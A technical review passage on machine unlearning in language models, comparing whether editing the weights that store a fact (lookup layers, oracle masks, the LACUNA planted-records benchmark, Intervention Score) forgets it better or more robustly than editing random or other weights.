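### Separating function from depth

Lookup layers beat output components even when the number of trainable weights is the same, so the size of the edit does not explain the difference. The published version also tests random sets of feed-forward layers and the feed-forward layers that each tracing method ranks highest. The lookup layers did better than all of these on multiple-choice questions, so their advantage there does not come merely from avoiding attention heads.

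None of these controls matches the lookup layers in depth. The lookup layers are mostly early, while the random feed-forward layers come from all over the network. A better control would train other layers at a similar depth. For example, the CounterFact selection in Gemma-2-9B skips layers 6 and 11 to 13, so one could compare training these four with training four neighbouring lookup layers. The tuning was also uneven, because Guo and colleagues searched for learning rates only for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, then reused those rates for the other selections.

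Other experiments give mixed results on whether early layers are the best place to edit. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), suppressing selected features at layer 3 of a small Gemma model reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions more than doing so at deeper layers. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to deep layers fail to erase knowledge across languages. But in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), editing layers 1 to 4 reduced a measure of remaining knowledge only from 5.8 to 4.8, while editing four middle and late layers reduced it to 1.4. The early edit also damaged the model's utility much more. *KUDA* (2026) found that layers whose feed-forward blocks had a large causal effect were better targets than layers dominated by attention, and that editing deeper layers did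 not reliably help. Depth alone therefore can't explain which edits work, though it may still have contributed to Guo and colleagues' results.

Their selection also relied on human knowledge of how models recall facts. They considered only feed-forward layers, although they found early attention heads in Gemma-7B that affected the representation of an athlete's sport. Software could automate the path patching, but someone would still have to supply the two-stage account and suitable pairs of right and wrong answers, which is harder for knowledge such as how to carry out a laboratory procedure. The account also may not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen models recall facts more through attention than through feed-forward layers.

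Another problem is that an edit confined to the early layers could leave a model able to recall facts it learned in fine-tuning, like the invented authors in TOFU. The late layers do some of the lookup for such facts. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, fine-tuned four models on facts about films, then copied the fine-tuned weights into the original model at selected token positions. Using these weights only at the first actor's name and the last token restored nearly all the new knowledge, while using them everywhere except those two positions restored almost none. In some cases either position was enough by itself. At the last token, the models retrieved facts partly through feed-forward blocks in the final layers.

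## The oracle experiment: does knowing the right location help?

Edits guided by causal tracing were easy to get around in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Tracing may have pointed to the wrong weights, or editing the right weights may help less than people assume. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in weights they had chosen. Unlearning in those weights worked no better than unlearning in others.

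### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues checked whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing finds a fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the feed-forward blocks, five neighbouring layers at a time, to get a tracing effect for each layer. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the output matrix of a single feed-forward layer. If the edit raises the false answer's probability from $p$ to $p'$, its success is

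$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues also tried to predict edit success from the choice of layer, with and without the tracing effect. The table gives the percentage of variation in success explained for four kinds of edit. The last kind closely imitates causal tracing: the model learns to give the true answer even when noise scrambles the subject's name.

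| Edit | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replace the fact, ROME | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Erase the fact, ROME | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Erase the fact, fine-tuning one layer | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Answer despite noise, fine-tuning five layers | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The erasure results are more relevant to unlearning. Fine-tuning a single layer left more room for tracing to help, but tracing still added only 0.3 points. Tracing was no more useful for replacing the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

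These results concern differences between facts. On average across many facts, tracing identifies roughly the part of a model where editing works best. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) edited 500 facts at once in models that generate text by filling in masked words. The best layers to edit overlapped with the layers that tracing identified but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

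Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that the model builds up in other layers. They could not test this against a known location, because nobody knew where GPT-J had stored the facts.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with 10% of the TOFU authors as the forget set. An unlearning method usually loses more retained knowledge the further it runs, so a comparison can depend on where each run stops. To avoid this, they mixed the weights from before unlearning, $\theta_o$, with the weights after it, $\theta_u$:

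$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives a series of models, each of which has forgotten more than the one before. These models lie on a straight line between two sets of weights, so they only approximate the stages of a real training run.

For each mixture, "forget strength" is 1 minus the extraction strength on the forget set, and "retain strength" is the extraction strength on the retain set. Lee and colleagues plot retain strength against forget strength and measure the area under the curve. If retain strength stays at 0.8 until forget strength reaches 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 as forget strength rises to 1, the area is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A method that forgot everything without lowering retain strength would score 0.8.

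Their other measure is forget quality when model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Utility has to be fixed because a ruined model can have high forget quality. Maini and colleagues expected even a random model to pass the forget quality test, since its preferences between right and wrong answers should resemble those of a model that never saw the forget set.

Researchers often report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of its p-value, according to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025). A score of −15 means a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵, and the best possible score is 0. The same paper found that forget quality depends heavily on which reference answers the test uses, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

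### Chosen value vectors against random ones

Lee and colleagues first tested existing localisation methods. They scored every value vector by its activation, by MemFlex's comparison of gradient directions and by WAGLE's mix of forget and retain gradients. They then trained the top 10% with NPO and compared the results with those for a random 10%, averaged over three draws. Higher is better in every column.

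| Value vectors trained | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activation | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

Random vectors did best in all four columns. Their lead over WAGLE in the first column is smaller than the variation between random draws, but most of the other gaps are well above that variation.

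The learning rates help to explain this. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate for each method until forgetting was almost complete. Random vectors needed a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, while vectors chosen by activation or WAGLE needed only 10⁻⁵. Those two scores seem to find vectors that strongly influence the forget set, but these vectors probably have a strong effect on the retained authors too. If every method had used the same low rate, updating random vectors would have caused less forgetting, and an experimenter might have credited the difference to good localisation.

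One objection is that neither WAGLE nor MemFlex was designed to score value vectors. WAGLE scores single weights, and averaging its scores over a whole vector lets positive and negative scores cancel. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran WAGLE on individual weights, training the top 80%. Random weights still did better, with a forget quality of −11.4 against −13.5 and almost the same area. The replication may not be exact, because Lee and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as the average curvature of the retain loss, while Jia and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for TOFU.

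They also tried training only 5% of the value vectors, and replacing NPO with RMU. In both cases WAGLE led by 0.005 in area but had lower forget quality. They did not run a similar second test for MemFlex, which selects whole modules in its original form.

### Planting the forget set in known weights

Random vectors might have won only because the scores chose badly. Lee and colleagues removed that possibility in a controlled experiment with three steps:

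1. They fine-tuned all the weights of a model on the retain set alone. The result, $\theta_r$, is also the model that perfect unlearning should produce.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, giving $\theta_o$.
3. They unlearned the forget set from $\theta_o$, training either the same vectors (the oracle mask) or an equally large random selection from the rest (the random mask).

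They repeated this with five random seeds and four objectives: NPO, RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). WGA is gradient ascent with more emphasis on tokens the model predicts confidently. DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the original answer. The table gives the averages for Llama.

| Objective | Area: random / oracle | p-value | Forget quality: random / oracle | p-value |
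|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| WGA | 0.586 / 0.593 | 0.61 | −10.3 / −10.0 | 0.46 |
| NPO | 0.625 / 0.619 | 0.71 | −9.5 / −8.6 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.497 / 0.492 | 0.66 | −13.3 / −13.6 | 0.68 |
| RMU | 0.506 / 0.502 | 0.37 | −13.8 / −13.6 | 0.39 |

The p-values come from shuffling points between the two curves and recomputing the difference. OLMo's results were similar. Across both models, the oracle mask was ahead in nine of 16 comparisons, and no p-value was below 0.31.

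A high p-value does not establish that two methods are equally good, especially with only five seeds. A rough calculation from the standard deviations for NPO on Llama suggests that an oracle advantage of more than about 0.015 in area is unlikely. Forget quality varied much more, so the data are still compatible with an advantage of about three points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the oracle mask does not greatly improve the balance between forgetting and retention, but it could have missed a moderate gain in forget quality.

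Both masks also left the model far from $\theta_r$. The best average forget quality, −8.56, corresponds to a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the test could still easily distinguish the two models. The oracle mask allowed a perfect edit, since the planted model differs from $\theta_r$ only in the target vectors and restoring their earlier values would recover $\theta_r$ exactly. None of the objectives came close to finding this edit. Knowing which vectors to change did not help much when the training signal gave so little information about their correct values.

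### Training toward the right layer outputs

Lee and colleagues considered this problem too. Their objectives judge only what the model produces at the end or, for RMU, push activations toward a random vector. Many settings of the target vectors can satisfy such an objective without returning to their values in $\theta_r$. They therefore tried a more direct signal on Llama, minimising

$$\sum_\ell \left\lVert M_\ell(x;\theta) - M_\ell(x;\theta_r) \right\rVert^2$$

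where $M_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward block in layer $\ell$. A developer could not normally do this, since anyone who already had $\theta_r$ would have no need for unlearning.

Lee and colleagues compared one oracle mask with three random ones. The random regions again did about as well, and they conclude that these regions can reproduce the layer outputs of $\theta_r$ to a similar degree. Their plots support that conclusion only indirectly, because they show the trade-offs between forgetting and retention, not the remaining distance between the outputs.

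### Why other weights can compensate

Suppose planting the forget set changes each target vector $v_i$ by $d_i$. Since a feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, an edit that adds $u_j$ to each vector in another region $R$ cancels the effect of planting on input $x$ if

$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j(x)\, u_j = -\sum_{i \in T} m_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $T$ is the target region and $m$ stands for the activations. Every input adds another condition of this kind. If $R$ has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs activate them in linearly independent patterns, some choice of $u_j$ meets all the conditions, whatever the planted changes were.

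In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 value vectors, so a 10% mask covers about 1,400 per layer. The forget set has 400 questions, each with many tokens, so exact cancellation at every token is unlikely. But an approximate match is enough for unlearning, and edits in other layers can correct some of the remaining error.

Compensation can also fail on inputs the edit did not account for. Suppose planting adds 2 to one coordinate of a target vector, and the target neuron has activation 1 on a forget-set question. Another neuron has activation 0.5, so adding −4 to the same coordinate of its value vector cancels the change. If a rephrased question gives activations of 1 and 0.1, the edit cancels only 0.4 of the 2, and most of the planted signal returns. On a retained question with activations of 0 and 0.5, the edit adds an unwanted −2. With thousands of neurons, training can find combinations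 that keep such errors small on the training inputs, but the knowledge may still return on others.

In ordinary fine-tuning, training a small random subset of a model's weights can work about as well as training all of them. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained random subsets of the weights in three OPT language models. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, training 0.1% of the weights gave an average score of 70.9 on 11 tasks, compared with 70.2 for training all of them. Smaller subsets needed higher learning rates. This may be one reason why editing random components caused almost no forgetting in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which reused learning rates tuned for other selections.

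Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the apparent advantage of localisation can disappear when the edit is improved. They started from a method that makes a model more truthful by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method chooses the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. With those fixed vectors, the chosen heads worked far better than random heads. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. Both came close to fine-tuning all the heads. Of 24 single heads they tried at random, five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, although none of the five distinguished true answers from false ones well.

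An edit can therefore succeed at a location that has no special connection to the behaviour. This weakens a common test of localisation methods, which is to edit the weights a method selects and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Limits of the planted test

The vectors in the target region had already been used in pretraining and in learning about the retained authors before planting, so the region was not a separate store for the forget set. Editing only those vectors can therefore damage other knowledge, which may be why the oracle mask did not improve retention. Real models probably also store different knowledge in the same weights, but the experiment does not rule out that localisation helps when a model stores unwanted knowledge separately.

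Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to knowledge that a model learned when all its weights were trained. They chose to train 10% of the value vectors partly because this taught the forget set about as well as training the whole model. This makes the planted model more realistic, but a model whose attention layers are also trained may still store facts differently.

They also tested the masks on invented personal records from LUME, using NPO. The area was 0.482 for the oracle mask and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44). This extends the result beyond TOFU's fictitious authors, but only to another set of short synthetic facts. Skills and hazardous knowledge from pretraining remain untested.

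Both masks drew value vectors from all depths of the network, so the comparison doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that editing the lookup layers makes forgotten facts harder to recover in a different question format. Testing that finding would require planting knowledge in particular layers and then changing the question format.

The most important omission is a relearning test. Under the random mask, the target vectors stay frozen, so the edit can only suppress the planted knowledge, however well it scores on forgetting and retention. The oracle mask allows erasure, although training may still produce values that only hide the facts. Boglioni and colleagues later ran a relearning test on planted personal data and found that email addresses were less likely to resurface with an oracle mask than with SimNPO, but numerical data were not.

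## LACUNA: grading methods on knowledge with a known location

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues ran the kind of relearning test that Lee and colleagues had left out. They used LACUNA, a pair of language models that hold invented personal records in known weights. They also measured to what extent existing unlearning methods edit those weights.

### Why an attribution score cannot be the answer key

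Grading a localisation method requires knowing where the knowledge is. Comparing its selected weights with those chosen by a trusted attribution method would measure only how far the two methods agree. For example, SalUn would have scored 91% on CIFAR-10 against Habbati and colleagues' Fisher mask even if both masks had missed the weights that stored the class.

A successful edit doesn't show where a model stores knowledge either, because Wang and Veitch's edits often worked just as well in random attention heads. Boglioni and colleagues therefore set the storage location before training the models on the records.

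Chang and colleagues had also planted sentences in known places, but they did not mix in ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities or use the resulting models to test unlearning.

### Planting records in individual weights

The records come from PANORAMA, a collection of 9,674 invented people whose details appear in encyclopedia-style articles, social media posts, reviews and marketplace listings. Boglioni and colleagues picked 1,200 of these people at random. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on 1.4 billion tokens of PANORAMA text, 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about the same people, and 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text.

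They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a mask covering a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no weight in more than one mask. The eligible weights are those in the attention and feed-forward blocks of every layer except the last two. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, each batch changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_k m^{(k)} \odot \nabla_\theta \ell_k$$

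where $\ell_k$ is the loss on example $k$ and $m^{(k)}$ is the mask of that person's group. For ordinary text the mask is all ones, so every weight changes. The six masks together take up 30% of the eligible weights. The other 70% learn only from ordinary text.

A smaller mask would locate the records more precisely, but with 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised enough records to be useful. Masks made of whole neurons and attention heads stored the records about as well as masks of scattered weights. Boglioni and colleagues chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about a model's architecture. Planting the records had little effect on scores in most tests of general ability.

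They then trained small adapters in the last two layers to make the models answer questions, using 150 people whom they left out of the unlearning tests. The tests cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. For each kind of detail, the forget set has 100 people from three of the groups, and the retain set has 100 from the other three. The model could reproduce the details of everyone in both sets. The forget mask combines three groups' masks, covering 15% of the eligible weights.

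The forget and retain questions always concern different kinds of detail. A model might have to forget some people's email addresses, for example, while still giving other people's licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues adopted this rule because some methods did badly when both sets covered the same kind of detail. The rule makes the task easier, since a model that stopped giving any email addresses would lose nothing on the retain set.

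### Scoring an edit by the weights it changes

Localisation precision in LACUNA is the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each weight first gets a score based on how unlearning changed it, such as the size of the change. At any threshold, some share of the weights inside the forget mask score above it, and so does some share of the weights outside. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second for every threshold. The area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a random weight from inside the mask outscores a random weight from outside, with ties counting as half:

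$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

A perfectly targeted edit scores 1, and an edit unrelated to the mask scores 0.5. Take five weights, two of them inside the mask:

| Weight | In forget mask? | Change in planting | Change in unlearning | Size of second change | Reversal score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Yes | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.12 |
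| B | Yes | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| C | No | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | +0.04 |
| D | No | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | +0.01 |
| E | No | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are six ways to pair an inside weight with an outside one. B changed more than C, D and E, while A changed more than only D and E. The inside weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so the AUC for size of change is 0.83.

The reversal score multiplies the two changes and flips the sign, so it is positive when unlearning moves a weight back toward its value before planting. Unlearning moved A back but pushed B further away. A now scores higher than all three weights it is paired with and B scores lower than all three, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

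Boglioni and colleagues calculate several scores of both kinds. They also calculate scores that compare each change with the change the same method makes when the masked weights hold no planted records, and use a classifier that combines all the scores. They report the highest AUC, which would be 0.83 for the five weights above. This judges each method by its most favorable score, but a high AUC does not establish that the method undid the planting.

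### Forgetting without precision

The tests include three existing methods and an oracle. Boglioni and colleagues chose SimNPO because *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a comparison of eight unlearning methods, ranked it first. AlphaEdit rewrites the output matrices of a few feed-forward layers, here layers 4 to 8, and is designed to restrict each change to directions that inputs about retained facts do not use. MemFlex trains the modules where forget and retain gradients diverge. The oracle applies gradient difference to the weights in the forget mask and freezes the rest.

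The table gives the results for email addresses, first for the 1B model and then for the 7B model. The forget and retain columns show the percentage of answer tokens that the model still got right. "General ability" is the average change, in percentage points, on four standard tests.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | General ability | Precision (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 37.1 | 58.8 / 69.2 | +1.0 / +0.6 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
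| MemFlex | 36.8 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 100 | −2.9 / −1.9 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 9.8 | 100 / 100 | −9.0 / −18.7 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 / 1.6 | 100 / 100 | −1.3 / −1.9 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

The oracle removed the most targeted knowledge while preserving the most of the rest. SimNPO also removed the targeted knowledge well, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail being removed. Small differences in general ability scores mean little, because scores on three of the four tests always changed in steps of two points, which suggests that each test had only 50 questions.

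AlphaEdit failed because questions about the people to forget and the people to retain produce similar activations in the model. Its restriction on edits therefore blocked much of the intended change, and stronger settings damaged the model's knowledge of both groups almost equally.

The oracle does not lead in forgetting for every kind of detail. The next table gives the percentage of forget-set tokens that each model still got right, again with the 1B model first.

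| Detail to forget | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 1.5 / 9.9 | 1.7 / 1.1 | 6.3 / 11.0 |
| Birth city | 0.0 / 0.3 | 6.8 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Driver's licence | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

SimNPO made both models forget phone numbers more completely than the oracle did, and MemFlex did about as well as the oracle on everything except email addresses in the smaller model. Neither method reliably edited the right weights, so a model can stop giving an answer without much targeted change to the weights that store it.

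Scores this close to zero may also be too low. A model never trained on data about these people would still predict the "@" in an email address and often the ".com" at the end, so it would probably get more than 1.6% of the tokens right. Unlearning is defined as matching such a model, but the tables do not include one.

### Reading the precision scores

The oracle's high precision follows from its design, since it can change nothing outside the mask. It falls short of 1 probably because some weights inside the mask did not move. If a share $p$ of them moved and the rest tied with the frozen weights outside, the AUC based on size of change would be

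$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)$$

An AUC of 0.915 then means that 83% moved. Rounding may have wiped out very small updates to the others.

SimNPO's 0.515 is too far from 0.5 to be sampling noise if the calculation used anything like the two million weights that Boglioni and colleagues allowed for, but it reflects hardly any targeting of the forget set. They also calculated precision with all six groups' masks counted as correct, and SimNPO's score for email addresses in the 1B model rose to 0.519. Suppose SimNPO changed the weights of the forget and retain groups equally. The forget mask's AUC would then be an average of 0.5, for comparisons with the retain groups' weights, and 0.519, for comparisons with the unreserved 70%:

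$$\tfrac{15}{85} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{70}{85} \times 0.519 \approx 0.516$$

This is almost exactly the published figure. SimNPO's edits seem to fall very slightly more often on weights that hold any of the planted records, perhaps because it trains on both sets.

The test disadvantages methods that select units larger than single weights. The masks are randomly scattered weights, so nearly the same fraction of the weights in every large unit is masked. A neuron with 4,000 outgoing weights would have about 600 in the forget mask, and chance would rarely shift that number by more than 50. Choosing neurons, modules or layers therefore could not by itself score much above 0.5. A method could still do better by changing the masked weights within its chosen modules more than the others, but Boglioni and colleagues looked for this in AlphaEdit and MemFlex and found no improvement. They did not test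 WAGLE or GRAIL, which score individual weights and so could in principle find the mask.

### What came back after further training

To test whether the forgotten details would resurface, Boglioni and colleagues repeated the models' question-answering training, using a separate group of people whose records the models had memorised. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set were people whose details it revealed at least once. The new training data contained nothing about the people in the forget set, so the models could not relearn the answers from it.

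AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise edits erase knowledge rather than just hiding it, as imprecise edits do.

Their appendices contain exceptions. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although its precision was about 0.51. With MemFlex, which had a precision of 0.500, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. The 7B model generally leaked much less than the 1B model, either because unlearning removed more knowledge from it or because the attack was too weak for a model of that size.

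Email addresses are the least convincing of the four kinds of evidence, because a model may be able to guess an address from a person's name. If so, 200 attempts could produce it even after complete erasure. In the 7B model, the oracle and SimNPO leaked mostly the same people's addresses. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some records are hard to unlearn, but these addresses may instead be easy to guess. Running the attack on a model that was never trained on these people's records would help separate the two explanations. A model is far less likely to guess a licence number, and for those the oracle had no advantage over SimNPO.

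### The missing random mask

Attributing the oracle's robustness to its precision would require an experiment that changes only the location of the edit. The natural control is a random mask of equal size, trained with gradient difference. The paper and its appendices do not include this control, gradient difference without a mask, or SimNPO confined to the forget mask. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) later tested a random selection on the 7B model, but did not include the forget mask or a relearning test for comparison.

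The oracle therefore differs from SimNPO in several ways besides precision, and at least two of them could affect leakage. First, SimNPO had forgotten less before the attack. In the smaller model it still got 17.7% of the email tokens right, against 1.6% for the oracle. On phone and licence numbers, where SimNPO's forgetting was nearly complete, the two methods leaked equally. Second, gradient difference keeps lowering an answer's probability long after SimNPO's effect has faded, so further training has more to undo. Boglioni and colleagues also tuned every method on a task that involved forgetting licence numbers, and the resulting settings may have suited SimNPO less well for forgetting email addresses.

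The edits also differ in depth. The attack trains adapters in the last two layers, which the forget mask does not cover. SimNPO has no mask, so part of its edit may be in those layers, where the attack can counteract it directly. Guo and colleagues had found that edits to late components are easier to get around. So a random mask over the same earlier layers might resist this attack as well as the oracle does.

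MemFlex is more comparable to the oracle in one respect, because its objective is also a form of gradient difference. In the 7B model, both methods reduced the share of correct email tokens to 1.6%, yet MemFlex leaked more addresses. This suggests that the location of the edit may matter even when the models appear to have forgotten equally well. But the methods also differed in learning rate, number of trainable weights and training length, with 20 epochs for MemFlex and 200 for the oracle.

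Across the four methods, the link between precision and robustness depends on the oracle, the only one with high precision. AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO had nearly the same precision but very different leakage, so precision cannot explain the differences among them. It is reasonable to suspect that precision makes forgetting more robust, but without the random mask, LACUNA has not established it.

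For a suitable control, the experimenter would choose 15% of the eligible weights, all from the 70% that no group used, and train them with gradient difference until the model had forgotten as much as the oracle. They would then run the same attack. If this model leaked more than the oracle, the location of the edit would be the likely reason.

### Why the two oracle experiments differ

Lee and colleagues found no reliable difference between the oracle and random masks, while the oracle in LACUNA beat every other method on email addresses. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues measured only forgetting and retention. In LACUNA, too, methods with almost no precision often matched the oracle on forgetting. The theoretical case for editing the right weights is clearest for preventing resurfacing, because an edit elsewhere leaves the planted values in place.

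Lee and colleagues varied only the location of the edit, so their result is better evidence than LACUNA's of how location affects forgetting and retention. In LACUNA, the oracle's better retention and smaller loss of general ability could come partly from freezing most of the model.

LACUNA also differs from the earlier experiment in a way that favours the oracle. In the earlier experiment, the planted weights also held retained facts, whereas Boglioni and colleagues stored the retained people's records in separate groups of weights, all of which the oracle freezes. These groups make up 15 of the 85 percentage points outside the forget mask, so about 18% of the weights in a random mask drawn from that region would hold retained records. Such a mask could do worse than the oracle only because it disturbs the retain set, so the control should use only unreserved weights.

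The separation is only partial, because ordinary text also updated every weight in the forget mask. Localisation should help most when unwanted knowledge is stored apart from the knowledge to keep, and this setup is still closer to that than the earlier experiment was. Ordinary training does nothing to separate the two. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localised in models trained this way, and suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start.

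## Intervention Score: choosing weights by the predicted effect of the edit

Boglioni and colleagues judge an unlearning method by whether it changes the weights that store the knowledge. Qian and colleagues argue that other weights may be better to change. They tested this on planted facts, then designed Intervention Score, which ranks each group of weights by how the planned edit would affect the model if it changed only that group.

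### Storing a fact in one place and editing another

Qian and colleagues planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-weight language model, through two "interfaces" (sets of numbers that training may change). One was some of the model's own weights, and the other was a LoRA adapter. The results imply that each interface received 18 facts. They then used a storage score, computed without any unlearning results, to predict which interface held each fact. The score's AUROC, the measure LACUNA uses for precision, was 0.981, which corresponds to correctly ranking 318 of the 324 possible pairs with one fact from each interface.

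Next, they used NPO to unlearn all 36 facts through each interface, and scored each result as the amount of forgetting minus the collateral damage. The adapter scored higher on 35 facts, by 0.19 on average. The interface that stored the fact was the better one to edit in only 17 cases.

The figure of 17 adds little to the adapter's 35 wins, because if one interface wins almost every time and each stores half the facts, the winner will match the storage location about half the time. The experiment shows that the adapter worked better wherever the fact was stored, so an accurate storage score did not help in choosing between the two interfaces.

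The adapter probably did better because of the kind of change it allows, not because of its location. Both interfaces had about six million trainable numbers and used the same batches, number of steps and random seeds, but an adapter can alter far more of a matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of its two thin matrices) has 131,072 trainable numbers. The product of the thin matrices can alter all 16.8 million entries, while training 131,072 entries directly alters less than 1% of them. Adapters also tend to need their own learning rate, and Qian and colleagues do not report the rates they used.

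Other experiments confirm that an adapter's capacity affects unlearning. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) reports stronger forgetting on four datasets as the rank rose from 2 to 16. In *LUNE* (2025), ranks of 2 and 4 gave worse results, and raising the rank beyond 16 helped little. But a higher rank also adds trainable parameters, so neither result explains why an adapter should beat an equal number of ordinary weights.

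An experimenter could isolate the effect of location by planting facts in two adapters of the same size in different layers, then unlearning each fact through both. Lee and colleagues' oracle experiment comes closer to this because both of its masks covered ordinary value vectors. It found no reliable benefit from editing the right location.

### Deriving the score

Let $u$ be the gradient of the unlearning objective at the original weights, so that a small training step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta u$. For a group of weights $G$, let $P_G$ keep the entries that belong to the group and set all others to zero. If only this group can change, a first-order expansion predicts the effect of the step on any other loss $\ell_q$:

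$$\ell_q(\theta - \eta P_G u) \approx \ell_q(\theta) - \eta \,\langle P_G \nabla \ell_q,\; P_G u \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The predicted rise in the loss, per unit of step size, is therefore

$$e_q = -\langle P_G \nabla \ell_q,\; P_G u \rangle$$

Qian and colleagues calculate this for four sets of examples: the forget set ($F$), the retain set ($R$), protected behaviour that the retain set doesn't cover ($P$), and neutral examples that reveal broad, unspecific changes ($N$). They combine the results into

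$$s(G) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R,\, e_P,\, 0)}{|e_N| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the predicted forgetting minus the larger of the two kinds of predicted damage. The denominator lowers the score of a group whose change would also affect neutral examples.

Suppose two groups have two weights each and the objective is gradient ascent, so $u$ is the forget gradient with its sign reversed.

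| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Update $u$ | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Forget gradient | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Retain gradient | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Protected gradient | (0.5, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Neutral gradient | (0.5, 1) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| $e_F$, $e_R$, $e_P$, $e_N$ | 5, 4, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Score | (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5 | (2 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 3.2 |

Editing A would cause more forgetting but raise the retain loss by almost as much. In B, both weights matter to the retain set, but the planned step moves them so that their effects on the retain loss cancel. A score based on the magnitude of each weight's retain gradient, like GRIN's, would count both weights as harmful.

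With gradient ascent, $e_F$ is the squared length of the group's forget gradient, and $e_R$ is the inner product of the forget and retain gradients. MemFlex normalizes this inner product to a cosine. Intervention Score therefore differs most from earlier scores when the objective's update is not plain gradient ascent.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, had already used the same inner product to compare unlearning objectives. They tracked it through training and found that gradient ascent affected both the forget and the retain data most strongly through the early layers. They also warn that the first-order approximation can be badly wrong once the weights have moved far, so they recalculate the inner product during training. Qian and colleagues calculate it once, at the start. They also use the raw gradient, whereas an optimiser such as Adam rescales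 the step for each weight, so the predicted update differs somewhat from the actual one.

### Why the objective changes the selection

In the main experiments, each group is a single value vector. Qian and colleagues tested the score on Natural-TOFU, their adaptation of TOFU, with a budget of about six million weights. In Llama 3 8B, this budget covers roughly 1,500 of the 459,000 value vectors.

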